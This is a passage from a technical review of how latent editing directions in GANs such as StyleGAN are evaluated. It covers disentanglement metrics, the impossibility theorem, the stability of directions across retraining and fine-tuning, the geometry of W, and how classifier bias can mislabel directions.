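Wu and colleagues designed Attribute Dependency to compare edits that have the same strength. Instead of moving every code by the same distance, they move each one until the score for the target attribute has changed by a set amount. They work with logits, a classifier's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities, because logits don't level off at 0 and 1. If Δlᵢ is the resulting change in the logit of another attribute i, σ(lᵢ) is that logit's standard deviation over generated images and k is the number of other attributes, then

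mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σᵢ |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ)]

A second version, max-AD, replaces the average over attributes with the largest value. Lower is better for both.

The formula in the paper has no absolute-value signs, so taken literally it would let increases and decreases cancel out. But Wu and colleagues describe the measure as the magnitude of the changes. They also include a control group of unedited faces that differ only in StyleGAN's noise inputs, to show how much the classifiers' outputs vary by chance. This control would be of little use if the changes were signed, because random increases and decreases would average out to about zero.

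Their test used faces that showed little or none of the target attribute, between the 50th and 75th percentiles of the classifier's ranking. For each face and each method, they used binary search to find the step length that moved the target logit by a quarter, a half, three quarters or one standard deviation. They kept 3,000 faces for which this search succeeded with every method.

Single style channels had a lower mean-AD than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN for gender, grey hair and lipstick at every edit strength. Their max-AD was also lower, and they changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network.

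Mean-AD and max-AD complement each other. Suppose an edit can affect 30 other attributes. One direction changes only one of them, by 1.5 standard deviations, and another changes all 30 by 0.05. Both directions have a mean-AD of 0.05, but their max-AD scores are 1.5 and 0.05. Most people would call the first edit entangled and hardly notice the side effects of the second.

This is the fairest of the face comparisons because it matches the strength of the edits, but it covers only three attributes, all of which have a known style channel. It doesn't test attributes without one, such as "young", for which the other two methods can still find a direction. It also keeps only the faces that every method could edit, so a method that failed on half the faces would not score lower for it.

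Like re-scoring, Attribute Dependency misses changes in any attribute that has no classifier, and it counts every related change as a fault. An edit towards male that also adds a beard scores worse than one that doesn't, even if the user wanted the beard.

These comparisons on faces share some weaknesses. The team behind one of the competing methods always ran the test and chose the attributes, never more than five. The scores came from classifiers trained on CelebA, which can themselves confuse correlated attributes. Each team had less of a stake in how its competitors ranked against each other, and the differences between those competitors were small. For example, Tzelepis and colleagues found GANSpace's directions about as selective as those of Voynov and Babenko.

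### Synthetic images with known factors

Measuring disentanglement on computer-drawn images requires no classifiers, because the program that draws them records every factor. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2021) used four datasets of such images to compare GANSpace, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's method, and its own new method. This comparison was not neutral either, since Babenko co-wrote the paper.

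Their own method, DeepSpectral, extends SeFa's idea to deeper layers. It computes the Jacobian of a later layer's output at one fixed code and uses its leading singular vectors as directions.

For three of the four datasets, the researchers trained eight StyleGAN2 generators that differed only in their random seed, and ran each method with five further seeds. For the fourth, Isaac3D, they trained a single generator. Each method supplied ten perpendicular directions in W. Multiplying a latent code w by the matrix N, whose columns are these directions, gives the code's coordinate along each one. The researchers then trained an encoder on 500,000 generated images to predict these ten coordinates from an image, and applied it to the original images, whose factors they knew.

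This setup avoids the problem with arbitrary axes because it uses each method's own directions as the axes. But a low score can now come from an encoder that predicts the coordinates badly or a generator that doesn't reproduce the data well, as well as from poor directions.

The main score is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor zₖ, it takes the coordinate that gives the most information about the factor and the one that gives the second most, and compares the two:

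MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best coordinate; zₖ) − I(second-best coordinate; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy. The score is 1 if, for each factor, one coordinate determines it and no other coordinate carries information about it. MIG is similar to completeness and has the same weakness, which is that a coordinate that mixes two factors can still score fairly well if no other coordinate carries information about either.

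The table gives the average MIG and its standard deviation.

| Method | Cars3D (3 factors) | 3D Shapes (6) | MPI3D (7) | Isaac3D (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 ± 0.029 | 0.188 ± 0.070 | 0.160 ± 0.022 | 0.190 ± 0.01 |
| SeFa | 0.137 ± 0.017 | 0.216 ± 0.073 | 0.198 ± 0.030 | 0.448 ± 0.005 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 ± 0.058 | 0.398 ± 0.086 | 0.155 ± 0.053 | 0.352 ± 0.07 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.107 ± 0.050 | 0.160 ± 0.061 | 0.073 ± 0.039 | 0.140 ± 0.043 |

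No method is best on all four datasets. GANSpace's and SeFa's scores on Cars3D and 3D Shapes are too close to rank, given how much they vary between seeds. SeFa's lead on MPI3D is probably real, because the difference between the two averages is 0.038, with an uncertainty of about 0.013 from eight independent generators.

SeFa's largest lead is on Isaac3D, but its standard deviation of 0.005 there is misleading. It reflects only variation in encoder training, because there was just one generator and SeFa is deterministic. On 3D Shapes, where the generators also varied, SeFa's standard deviation was 0.073, so a second generator trained on Isaac3D might have given a very different result. DeepSpectral's scores also vary because they combine results from three layers.

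Voynov and Babenko's method has the lowest average on three of the datasets. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that limiting it to ten directions put it at a disadvantage, because it doesn't rank its directions, so the best ten couldn't be picked from a larger set. This fits the earlier result on BigGAN, where raters accepted far fewer directions from a set of 15 than from a set of 120.

Most of these scores are low in absolute terms, with an average gap between the best and second-best coordinates of less than a quarter of the factor's entropy. Khrulkov and colleagues nevertheless found them competitive with variational autoencoders trained for disentanglement. On Isaac3D, SeFa's 0.448 also compares well with the 0.404 of InfoStyleGAN, a StyleGAN whose training includes a term that encourages disentanglement. Even the best result on 3D Shapes mixed an object's shape with its size.

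A different metric can reverse the ranking. Modularity measures whether each coordinate gives information about only one factor. If mᵢₖ is the mutual information between coordinate i and factor k, and θᵢ is the largest of these values for that coordinate, the coordinate scores

1 − Σ mᵢₖ² / (θᵢ²(K − 1))

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. Ten coordinates that all describe the same factor would therefore get a perfect score. In a smaller experiment with Progressive GAN on 3D Shapes, DeepSpectral had the highest MIG (0.138) and the lowest modularity (0.900). Voynov and Babenko's method had the lowest MIG (0.106) and the highest modularity (0.940). Locatello and colleagues had already compared six disentanglement metrics on variational autoencoders, and found that modularity was the only one that didn't tend to agree with the others.

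The synthetic test leaves out correlated attributes, which cause the most trouble on faces. Older men, for example, wear glasses more often than other people do. In the synthetic datasets, the factors vary independently, so a wall's colour is unrelated to the object in front of it. The test also includes only unsupervised methods, so it can't measure how much labels would have helped.

### The impossibility theorem

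The comparisons show that unsupervised directions are sometimes, but not always, well separated. Locatello and colleagues' theorem explains why no unsupervised method can guarantee a good result on every dataset.

The theorem has three premises. First, an image depends on at least two factors, z₁ to z_d. Second, the factors are independent, so their joint density is the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Third, the learning method has access only to the images and makes no assumptions about which factors or which kinds of generator are more likely.

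From the first two premises, Locatello and colleagues construct a second set of factors, ẑ = f(z), that has exactly the same distribution as the first although every ẑᵢ depends on every zⱼ. The construction has four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, the chance of a value no larger than the one observed. This makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform factor into a standard Gaussian one.
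3. Multiply the vector of Gaussian factors by an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) with no zero entries. This mixes all the factors, but independent standard Gaussians have the same joint distribution afterwards.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

With two Gaussian factors, such as hair length and head angle, only the third step is needed. One possible result is ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Here ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are independent standard Gaussians, but changing only hair length changes both.

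A generator that converts ẑ back to z and then generates an image from z produces the same images with the same probabilities as the original. By the third premise, the learning method cannot distinguish between the two descriptions.

The theorem allows for disentanglement in practice, but only with assumptions that suit the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* adds that some models may naturally reach the disentangled solution.

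The third premise fails for a search inside a trained generator. SeFa uses the generator's weights, which can differ between two generators that produce identical images. It also finds the same edits when Z is rotated. If R is a rotation and we replace every code z by Rz and the first layer's matrix A by ARᵀ, the singular vectors rotate with the codes. But those edits need not match single attributes. Choosing directions for their large weights, large variance or easily distinguished effects is the kind of assumption the theorem requires, and it may or may not suit a given set of photographs.

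StyleSpace relies instead on the axes that the generator's architecture fixes. The theorem can't tell us whether those axes match attributes that people recognise.

The second premise also fails for faces, because age, gender and glasses are correlated. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors, but they haven't proved it. The theorem doesn't apply to InterFaceGAN, because its classifier supplies labels. It also doesn't determine whether a particular direction is selective, which anyone with suitable classifiers can test by re-scoring.

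Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven datasets, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method and setting together explained 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent came from the random seed. A model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting if it had a better seed. These percentages may not apply to GANs, but the face comparisons by Shen and Zhou and by Wu and colleagues each used a single trained generator per test, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

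## Whether a direction is stable

Most of the scores compared so far come from one search in one generator, so they don't show whether a second search would find the same direction. Fresh samples, a new training run or fine-tuning could each change what a method returns. A direction can also act differently on different starting codes, or stop working beyond a certain distance. A direction that is stable in one of these five ways may not be stable in the others. SeFa, for example, returns the same vectors from the same weights every time, but one of those vectors could still add wrinkles to some faces and not to others.

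### Searching again with new samples

GANSpace estimates the covariance matrix of W from random codes, so the components differ from sample to sample. How far a component turns depends mainly on the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest others. If two eigenvalues are equal, the codes vary equally in every direction in the plane of the two components, so any two perpendicular axes in that plane could serve as components. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small sampling error can turn the components a long way.

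Suppose codes in two dimensions have variances of 2.00 and 1.95 along the coordinate axes and no covariance. In a sample of 10,000 Gaussian codes, the measured covariance typically misses zero by √(2.00 × 1.95 / 10,000), or about 0.02. The first component then turns by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.02 / (2.00 − 1.95) = 0.8

This gives θ ≈ 19 degrees. For each unit along the turned component, the code moves 0.33 units along the second axis. If the first axis changes hair colour and the second changes age, a hair colour slider that uses the turned component also changes age. The measured variances contain errors too. In about one sample in ten, the second axis has the larger measured variance, so the two components swap places.

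With variances of 7 and 5, the same error of 0.02 turns the axis by only 0.6 degrees. An error of about 0.06 is more typical for variances of that size, and it still turns the axis by less than 2 degrees.

Härkönen and colleagues used a million samples, which makes the errors ten times smaller than with 10,000. We can roughly estimate the gaps between neighbouring variances in their face model from the shares of variance they published. The first 100 components account for 85 per cent of the variance and the next 100 for 7.5 per cent. If the decline is steady, neighbouring variances in this range differ by about 2.4 per cent, and a component would typically turn by about 4 degrees. Between components 100 and 400, neighbouring variances differ by only about 0.6 per cent, and the typical turn is about 17 degrees. GANSpace's named face edits use components numbered below 60, so most of them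 should change little with a new sample.

The subspace spanned by several components is often more stable than the individual components, because rotating two axes within their plane leaves the plane unchanged. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight coordinates of a cat image and randomised the rest, the result depended on the gap between the eighth and ninth eigenvalues, not on the gaps among the first eight. An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, so a slider that added glasses in one run may remove them in the next.

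SeFa draws no samples, so it returns the same directions on every run, except possibly for their signs, as long as the user chooses the same layers and normalization. However, a direction that mixes age and gender is just as repeatable as one that doesn't.

Classifier directions depend on both the sampled codes and the labels. Using more codes reduces the variation due to sampling. With three faces in each group, the difference of class means has a cosine of about 0.25 with the true direction, so two independent attempts would have a cosine of about 0.06 (0.25 squared) with each other, hardly more than two random vectors. With 10,000 faces in each group, the figure would exceed 0.98. But more codes don't remove errors in the labels. If two classifiers label different faces as old, their age directions will differ however many faces they score.

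Directions trained to be distinguishable from one another also depend on the random seed used in training. A single style channel is an existing axis, so its direction can't change. A new set of example images can change which channel ranks first, but not what that channel does.

### Training the generator again

Retraining a generator from a different random start means the old directions can't be directly reused. The new mapping network learns its own coordinates for W. In StyleSpace, the same kind of feature map can end up at a different position in its layer, because reordering the channels together with their weights leaves the images unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect channel (9, 6) to control gender in a second generator.

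Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021), in *StyleAlign*, tested this on two StyleGAN2 models trained on FFHQ from different random initializations. They looked for localized channels using the method of the earlier StyleSpace study, but counted a channel only if it had its strongest effect in the same region in more than 75 per cent of images, rather than the original 50 per cent. They found 260 such channels in one model and 278 in the other.

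Only 22 channel numbers appeared in both lists, and only 5 of those affected the same region in both models. Chance explains those 5 matches well, since we would expect about 3.6 given the sizes of the regions.

The number of channels per region, however, was mostly similar in the two models. The first and second models had 19 and 22 channels for eyebrows, 5 and 5 for eyes, 41 and 44 for ears, and 21 and 19 for the nose. The largest difference was for hair, with 62 and 85. Retraining therefore seems to produce similar sets of controls with different channel numbers. The evidence is limited to two models, and a count of hair channels doesn't show whether both models have one for a particular feature, such as a fringe.

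For the other methods, stability means that a new search in the new generator finds a direction with the same effect. The best evidence comes from synthetic scenes, where SeFa's scores on one dataset varied between training runs by about a third of their average.

### Fine-tuning the generator

Fine-tuning continues training an existing generator on new images. Because it starts from the old weights, the old directions are much more likely to still work. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the face generator on cartoons, on portraits from art (the MetFaces dataset) and on photographs of dogs.

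To find out which parts had changed, they reset one part of each fine-tuned generator at a time to its old weights. Resetting the convolutions that process feature maps changed the images most. Resetting the mapping network changed them only slightly, even for dogs. For cartoons, resetting the affine maps that turn w into style parameters also made little difference. The same z therefore still gives nearly the same w and, for similar subjects, nearly the same style parameters. Fine-tuning mostly changes how the convolutions use those parameters.

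In the pictures, pose, age and gender directions from InterFaceGAN had the same effects on cartoons and portraits as on the original faces. So did single channels for bangs, smiling and gaze. Wu and colleagues also searched for localized channels separately in the original and new generators and counted those that affected the same region in both. The table compares three generators with the original.

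| Region | Channels in the original | Still there after fine-tuning on MetFaces | Still there after fine-tuning on dogs, then faces again | Shared with a separately trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 19 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Eyes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Ears | 41 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| Nose | 21 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Mouth | 32 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Neck | 46 | 18 | 15 | 1 |
| Clothes | 34 | 13 | 19 | 1 |
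| Hair | 62 | 10 | 33 | 2 |
| Total | 260 | 96 | 117 | 5 |

After fine-tuning on MetFaces, 37 per cent of the channels passed the test again in the same region, and none moved to another. The share that kept the same effect may be higher, because a channel that falls from 80 to 70 per cent of images fails the test even if its effect has hardly changed.

The channels were less stable for dogs, with only 33 of the 260 staying localized, and many of those had shifted to a related part of the body. Thirteen hair channels now affected the dog's ears, and four clothing channels affected its torso. Ten mouth channels moved to the nose, but the segmentation network for dogs had no mouth region, so this may not be a real change. In the pictures, controls for black hair darkened the fur, while those for glasses, lipstick and beards had no visible effect.

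Wu and colleagues then trained the dog generator on human faces again, and 117 of the original channels returned to their old regions. They conclude that the controls had been hidden rather than erased. Judging by the separately trained model, learning faces from scratch would have produced only about 5 matches.

Some of the agreement could come simply from position, since faces in FFHQ and dogs in the other dataset both sit in the middle of the picture. To test this, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the face generator on FFHQ images that they had shifted right, shifted down or turned upside down. They checked five channels after each change, and the channels kept their function in 11 of the 15 cases. With the upside-down images, only the channels for gaze and blond hair did. The smile channel (6, 501) controlled a receding hairline instead, because the forehead was now where the mouth had been.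 Position therefore matters for some channels but can't explain all the agreement.

A direction can keep a broad effect even after the generator is fine-tuned on a very different subject. One direction that turned faces also turned churches after fine-tuning on photographs of churches. It still changed the viewpoint after two rounds of fine-tuning, first on dogs and then on bedrooms. These examples are pictures showing the effect of a single direction, and the same generators probably lost most finer controls.

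### Different starting faces

Even within a single face generator, the same edit can work on some faces and not others. Härkönen and colleagues found that their wrinkle edit aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's. Their make-up and lipstick edits worked on faces that looked female but had little or no effect on faces that looked male. The results of the baldness and white hair edits also varied with the starting face, but the edit for turning the head worked on every face they tried.

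One edit made a face more masculine, and another changed its age. Each worked separately. With both applied, the generator produced three of the four extreme combinations as expected, but not the fourth, a masculine young boy.

The likely cause is the training photographs, which contain few children with wrinkles and few men with visible lipstick. In StyleGAN2, this could stop an edit because scaling up a feature map adds almost nothing where the map is close to zero, as the map for wrinkles may be on a child's face. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody in these experiments inspected the maps.

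Such failures are easy to miss in an average. If a lipstick edit raises the classifier's score by 1.0 on half the faces and doesn't change it on the other half, re-scoring gives an average effect of 0.5, the same as for an edit that works moderately well on every face. The spread of the changes, or separate averages for men and women, would distinguish the two cases.

In BigGAN, a direction can also mean different things for different classes of object. Härkönen and colleagues found that component 6 zoomed the picture in every class they tested, but a later component that makes the picture bluer could suggest winter in one class and night in another. Early components, which control the geometry, seem to generalise better than later ones.

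### Local directions and the shape of W

These examples compare a few faces by eye. The local directions that Choi and colleagues computed from the mapping network's Jacobian, J, allow a more general test of whether W has the same structure everywhere. At each code, the singular value decomposition of J gives pairs of unit vectors, uᵢ in Z and vᵢ in W, with

Juᵢ = σᵢvᵢ

A small step of length t along uᵢ moves w by σᵢt along vᵢ. The vectors vᵢ, ordered from the largest σᵢ to the smallest, form the local basis. If σ₁ is 4 and σ₂ is 0.1, the mapping network stretches steps along u₁ fourfold and shrinks steps along u₂ to a tenth. Codes near w are therefore spread out along v₁ and tightly packed along v₂, and moving along v₂ quickly leaves the region the mapping network produces.

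The mapping network is built from linear layers and piecewise-linear activation functions, so it is close to a single affine map within each of many small regions of Z. Its Jacobian changes only when z crosses from one region to another, which is why codes that are very close together have similar local bases.

To compare two codes, Choi and colleagues took the subspaces spanned by the k leading directions at each and measured the principal angles between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among vectors perpendicular to those already used. The geodesic distance combines them:

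d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₖ²)

Two planes in ordinary space always share a line, so their first angle is 0. If the planes are tilted 30 degrees from each other, the second angle is 30 degrees and the distance is 0.52 radians. Identical subspaces have a distance of 0.

The distances were much larger for 1,000 pairs of random codes than for 1,000 pairs whose z vectors were 0.1 apart. Choi and colleagues conclude that W is warped and that any single set of global directions can have only limited success.

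The closeness of GANSpace's subspace to the local ones is only weak evidence of agreement, because an average is usually closer to the items averaged than they are to one another. For ordinary vectors, the typical distance between two random members is √2 times the typical distance to the mean. The local subspaces also lie closer to one another than random subspaces do, which is better evidence of agreement. SeFa's subspace was farther from the local ones than GANSpace's was. By one of the two distance measures, it was about as far from a local subspace as the local subspace at another random code would be.

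#### How many directions matter at one code

The local basis contains 512 directions, but most hardly matter. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* reports that the 150th singular value in W is about 0.005 times the first. It treats the smallest values as noise and uses a series of statistical tests to decide where the noise begins, which removes up to 90 per cent of the candidates. The number removed depends on a threshold the user sets beforehand.

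The paper checked the estimate by moving w two units along one local direction, then searching for a z that the mapping network maps to the new point. The remaining error grew for later directions because the network could not produce a point close to the target.

A curved space can have fewer dimensions near each point than we need to contain the whole space. A circle is one-dimensional at each point, but we need two dimensions to contain all of it because its direction keeps changing. If W curves similarly, this would help explain why GANSpace needs 100 global components to cover 85 per cent of the variance when fewer may be enough near a given code.

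The same paper defines Distortion as the average distance between subspaces at random codes divided by the average distance at close codes. It compares this score with how much worse images became along GANSpace's first component than along the first local direction. The correlations were 0.98, 0.81 and 0.70 in three StyleGAN2 models. Each seems to use only six layers of the mapping network, and with six points a correlation below about 0.81 could easily arise by chance. The results still fit the idea that global directions work worse where local directions vary more between codes. The seventh layer of the mapping network had about as little distortion as W, which is the output of the eighth.

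#### Averaging the local directions

If local directions partly agree, averaging them might give a better global set. Choi and colleagues averaged the local bases at 1,000 random codes. They first found the subspace with the smallest sum of squared geodesic distances to the local subspaces. Then they rotated the axes inside it, as they had done with GANSpace's axes.

Within SeFa's own subspace, the same kind of rotation raised the DCI score from 0.307 to 0.337 and improved the FID, measured after a move of two units, from 11.79 to 7.89. The full average, which also chooses the subspace, had an FID of 7.49, compared with 8.90 for GANSpace. The FID comparison has two weaknesses. It appears to test only one direction from each set, and the effect of moving two units can depend on the direction. Such a move is ordinary along a direction in which codes vary a lot, but it may take the code far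 from those the generator was trained on if they vary little in that direction.

#### What the warping means for one global direction

Suppose the best direction for an attribute at some code is 30 degrees from the global direction. A one-unit step along the global direction then moves the code 0.87 units in the best direction and 0.5 units perpendicular to it. The edit loses little of its strength, but the perpendicular movement may change other attributes.

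However, the experiments on W measure where the mapping network puts its codes, not the best direction for any attribute. A given step in w changes the style parameters in the same way from any starting point, and the rest of the generator determines how that change affects an attribute. The directions in which codes are most spread out could therefore vary across W while the direction for smiling stays nearly the same. Linear boundaries fit well in W, which suggests that this is at least partly true.

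An experiment by Choi and colleagues shows that a path through W can keep faces realistic without reliably ageing them. They started in StyleCLIP's global direction for "old" and divided a long move into short steps, recomputing the local basis after each one so that the path could bend with W. When each step followed the local direction most similar to the previous step, the pictures stayed realistic but the faces didn't reliably become older. When each step followed the local direction most similar to the original "old" direction, the faces did age, with more variety than on a straight path. In their examples, the straight path mainly added wrinkles before the image broke down.

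Recent work on interfaces also supports using local directions to keep images realistic. Li and colleagues measured how far users' selected points lay from the region of known codes. They report that their local components carried less risk of unreliable images than global ones, which can take users far from that region.

### How far a direction works

In Z, we can calculate how unusual a move is. If z has independent standard Gaussian coordinates and n is a unit vector, then

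n·z = n₁z₁ + n₂z₂ + … + n₅₁₂z₅₁₂

A random code's position along a unit direction n is a weighted sum of independent standard Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian. Its mean is 0, and its variance is n₁² + n₂² + … + n₅₁₂², which is 1 because n has length 1. The position is therefore a standard normal variable, however many dimensions Z has. The chance that a code lies more than 5 units from zero along n is about one in 1.7 million, so we would expect fewer than one such code among the 500,000 sampled for InterFaceGAN.

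In this region, InterFaceGAN's gender edit turned one person into another. The length of an edited code is a poor way to detect that it has entered the region, because the code is unusual in only one direction. A typical code has a length of about 22.6, and a move of 5 units usually raises it only to about 23.2.

The code's final position matters rather than the distance it moved. Moving 4 units takes a code from −2 to 2, which is quite ordinary, but the same move takes a code from 2 to 6, where the generator has almost certainly never received a code in training.

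Adding a rare attribute is more likely to move a code to where few codes lie. Suppose one face in twenty wears glasses, and a face wears them exactly when n·z exceeds a threshold. The threshold is then 1.64. A face with n·z = 0 has to move 1.64 units to reach the threshold and another 1.64 to get equally far past it. Its n·z is then about 3.3, a value that only one code in 2,000 reaches. For an attribute that half the faces have, the threshold is 0, and most edits can stay among common codes.

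W has no such fixed scale, so GANSpace's sliders use standard deviations. Härkönen and colleagues found that the limit of two standard deviations applied to roughly the first ten components. But an edit for face roundness, which applies component 37 to the first five layers, worked between −20 and 20. For this test they used truncation, which moves every starting code 30 per cent of the way towards the average and leaves more room to edit it before it reaches the edge.

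The generator can sometimes handle codes that it was not trained on, even 20 standard deviations from the mean, where a random code would almost never lie. This is partly because later components have smaller standard deviations. If one component has a hundredth of another's variance, 20 standard deviations along the first is the same distance in W as 2 along the second. Applying the edit to only five layers probably helps too. Codes that are unlikely in training may still fail, but there is no precise limit, and each direction needs its own range.

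Combining edits reduces how far each one can go before the image deteriorates. Choi and colleagues moved codes along two directions at once and arranged the results in a grid. With GANSpace's components, images stayed fairly stable along each axis but deteriorated in the corners, while with local directions they stayed stable across the whole grid. A corner is √2 times as far from the centre as the end of an axis, so we would expect some deterioration there even if the two edits didn't interfere with each other.

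### Photographs and unusual starting codes

Distance can be a problem even before a photograph is edited, because the code found by inversion may lie outside the region the mapping network produces. In their StyleSpace study, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman reported that inverting a photograph into S gave the most accurate reconstruction but the worst codes for editing.

Inversion into S is more accurate because it can adjust every style parameter separately, so it can match details that no code in W would produce. But the resulting code may combine style parameters in ways that never occurred in training. The search for a smile channel and the tests of its side effects all used ordinary codes. In a code with an unusual combination, the channel's feature map may be active in the wrong places, or other maps may respond to a change in the channel in ways the tests didn't show.

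Translation between generators involves a similar trade-off. Wu and colleagues inverted photographs of animals into several spaces of one generator, then passed the codes to a generator fine-tuned on another kind of animal. W+ arguably gave the best reconstructions, but the translated animals often had the wrong colours. Codes found by optimization in Z reproduced the photographs less closely but gave the best translations. The cause is partly different here, because fine-tuning had changed the mapping network, which codes in W+ bypass.

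The face edits used e4e, an encoder that predicts a W+ code from a photograph and is designed to keep that code close to the ones the mapping network produces. This makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate, but directions found on generated faces are more likely to work on the photograph.

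## Whether a direction means what its label says

A direction can give the same result in every search and on every face and still be mislabeled. Suppose a direction called "smile" widens the mouth slightly and also adds lipstick. The attribute classifier used to find it may score faces with lipstick as smiling. The generator may have learned a correlation between smiling and lipstick from its training photographs. Or someone may have looked at a few pictures, noticed only the change in the mouth, and chosen the name from that.

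### A smile classifier that reacts to beards

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, used latent edits to find out what a smile classifier responds to. They trained both the classifier and a Progressive GAN with 128-dimensional latent codes on CelebA. An encoder network estimated a code for each photograph. For each attribute, they took 800 codes from photographs that people had marked as showing it and 800 from photographs without it. They trained a linear classifier on 80 per cent of these codes and used the normal to its decision boundary as the direction.

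Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA. To keep it out of their directions, the researchers made smiling equally common in the two groups and also balanced them by gender. They then moved random codes one unit along each direction and counted how often the smile classifier's decision changed. The table lists these counts alongside the classifier's error rates on real photographs, from the same paper.

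| Attribute | "Smiling" became "not smiling" after the edit | "Not smiling" became "smiling" after the edit | Real smiles missed (with / without the attribute) | False smiles (with / without the attribute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% | 13.0% / 6.7% | 10.5% / 14.7% |
| Stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% | 8.1% / 6.8% | 12.0% / 14.7% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% | 6.4% / 11.7% | 15.3% / 10.7% |
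| Heavy makeup | 1.6% | 12.4% | 4.1% / 9.8% | 19.0% / 12.3% |
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% / 11.3% | 17.5% / 12.1% |
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% | 6.5% / 8.2% | 13.4% / 17.7% |

The paper does not compare the goatee direction with random directions, which would also change the classifier's decision for some faces near its threshold. But random steps should on average change about as many decisions one way as the other, whereas adding a goatee changed "smiling" to "not smiling" far more often than the reverse.

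The results on real photographs mostly match those from the edits. For the first five attributes, both error rates differ as the edits suggest they would. For example, the classifier misses about twice as many smiles on faces with goatees. The evidence on age is mixed, because the classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds on young faces.

Neither test isolates the cue completely. In the photographs, people with goatees also differ from the others in gender. In the edits, the makeup direction sometimes removed a beard or changed hair length. Still, if we used this classifier to find a smile direction with InterFaceGAN's method, that direction would probably also add lipstick and remove beards.

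### Why a classifier can't check its own direction

Judging a direction with the classifier that produced it is circular and can be badly misleading. Suppose latent codes are isotropic, smiling depends on position along one axis, and lipstick depends on position along another. If the smile classifier's score is the amount of smiling plus half the amount of lipstick, the direction we get from it is (1, 0.5), scaled to length 1, so moving along it changes lipstick as well as smiling.

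Moving one unit along this mixed direction raises smiling by 0.89, lipstick by 0.45 and the classifier's score by 1.12. Moving one unit along the pure smile axis raises the score by only 1.00, so the direction with the side effect scores higher than the one without it. Any linear score rises fastest along its own gradient, whatever the score measures, so a large increase shows only that the search found the gradient.

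A lipstick classifier would reveal the side effect here, but only if someone thought to check for lipstick. The edits could also be scored with a second smile classifier, trained on other photographs. If lipstick has no effect on its score, the mixed direction scores 0.89 and the pure one 1.00, which is the right order. But if its weight on lipstick is above about 0.24, roughly half the first classifier's weight, the mixed direction scores higher, as it did with the first classifier.

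Classifiers trained on different data can still make the same mistakes. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, a dataset meant to be more balanced. Both tended to make more errors on women with short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided using classifier labels to find their own latent directions, because a classifier's biases would carry over into the directions.

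Re-scoring tests a direction by assuming that the classifier is reliable. Denton and colleagues used the same formula to measure the classifier's sensitivity, assuming instead that the direction was reliable. A researcher can't tell from the resulting number alone whether the direction or the classifier is wrong.

Denton and colleagues' direction for high cheekbones changed the smile classifier's output, but the pictures showed that it also changed the mouth, so they concluded that they could infer nothing about bias from this result. The mouth changed even though smiling was equally common among people with and without high cheekbones. One possible reason is that the labels record only whether a person smiles, and people with high cheekbones may have smiled more broadly. For directions such as makeup and youth, Denton and colleagues judged by eye that the expression stayed the same, and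 recommended that future work use human raters.

### Associations from the training photographs

Directions found without a classifier can also have side effects. In GANSpace's car generator, Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also put it on a more open road, while family cars appeared in woods or on city streets. They suggest this reflects the usual backgrounds in car advertisements. In the face generator, the male extreme of the gender edit seemed to place the person in front of a microphone, while the female side gave a more frontal portrait. Turning a dog often also opened its mouth.

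Each label describes only part of what its direction changes. The gender edit also affects microphones, so someone who used it to test a face classifier could mistake the classifier's response to microphones for a response to gender.

One of the paper's reviewers argued that the change of background is not a flaw if the dataset contains no sporty cars in the original setting. In that case the edit reveals something about the data. This is fair if the aim is to explore what a generator has learned, but it doesn't help a user who wants a sportier car in the same street, or a researcher who wants to change one thing at a time.

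The training photographs are a plausible but untested explanation for the car and microphone examples, since Härkönen and colleagues didn't report how often these combinations occur in the data. Counting them would help, as it did when Shen and colleagues compared how age, gender and eyeglasses correlate in generated faces and in photographs. Retraining on different photographs would be a stronger test. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which StyleGAN2-ADA stopped favouring white faces after training on equal numbers of white and Black faces. That result shows that the photographs determine how often each kind of face appears, but not how retraining would change a direction's side effects.

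### Names given after a few pictures

NeurIPS accepted GANSpace (Härkönen et al., 2020) and published its four reviews. Reviewer 1 objected that most of the results were qualitative, which made it hard to tell whether the directions were disentangled. Reviewer 2 also noted that the evaluation was mostly qualitative, but supported the paper. Reviewer 3 found no major problems. Reviewer 4 asked how the researchers had chosen the direction for glasses and how many directions they had looked at before choosing it, and called the process manual, subjective and tedious.

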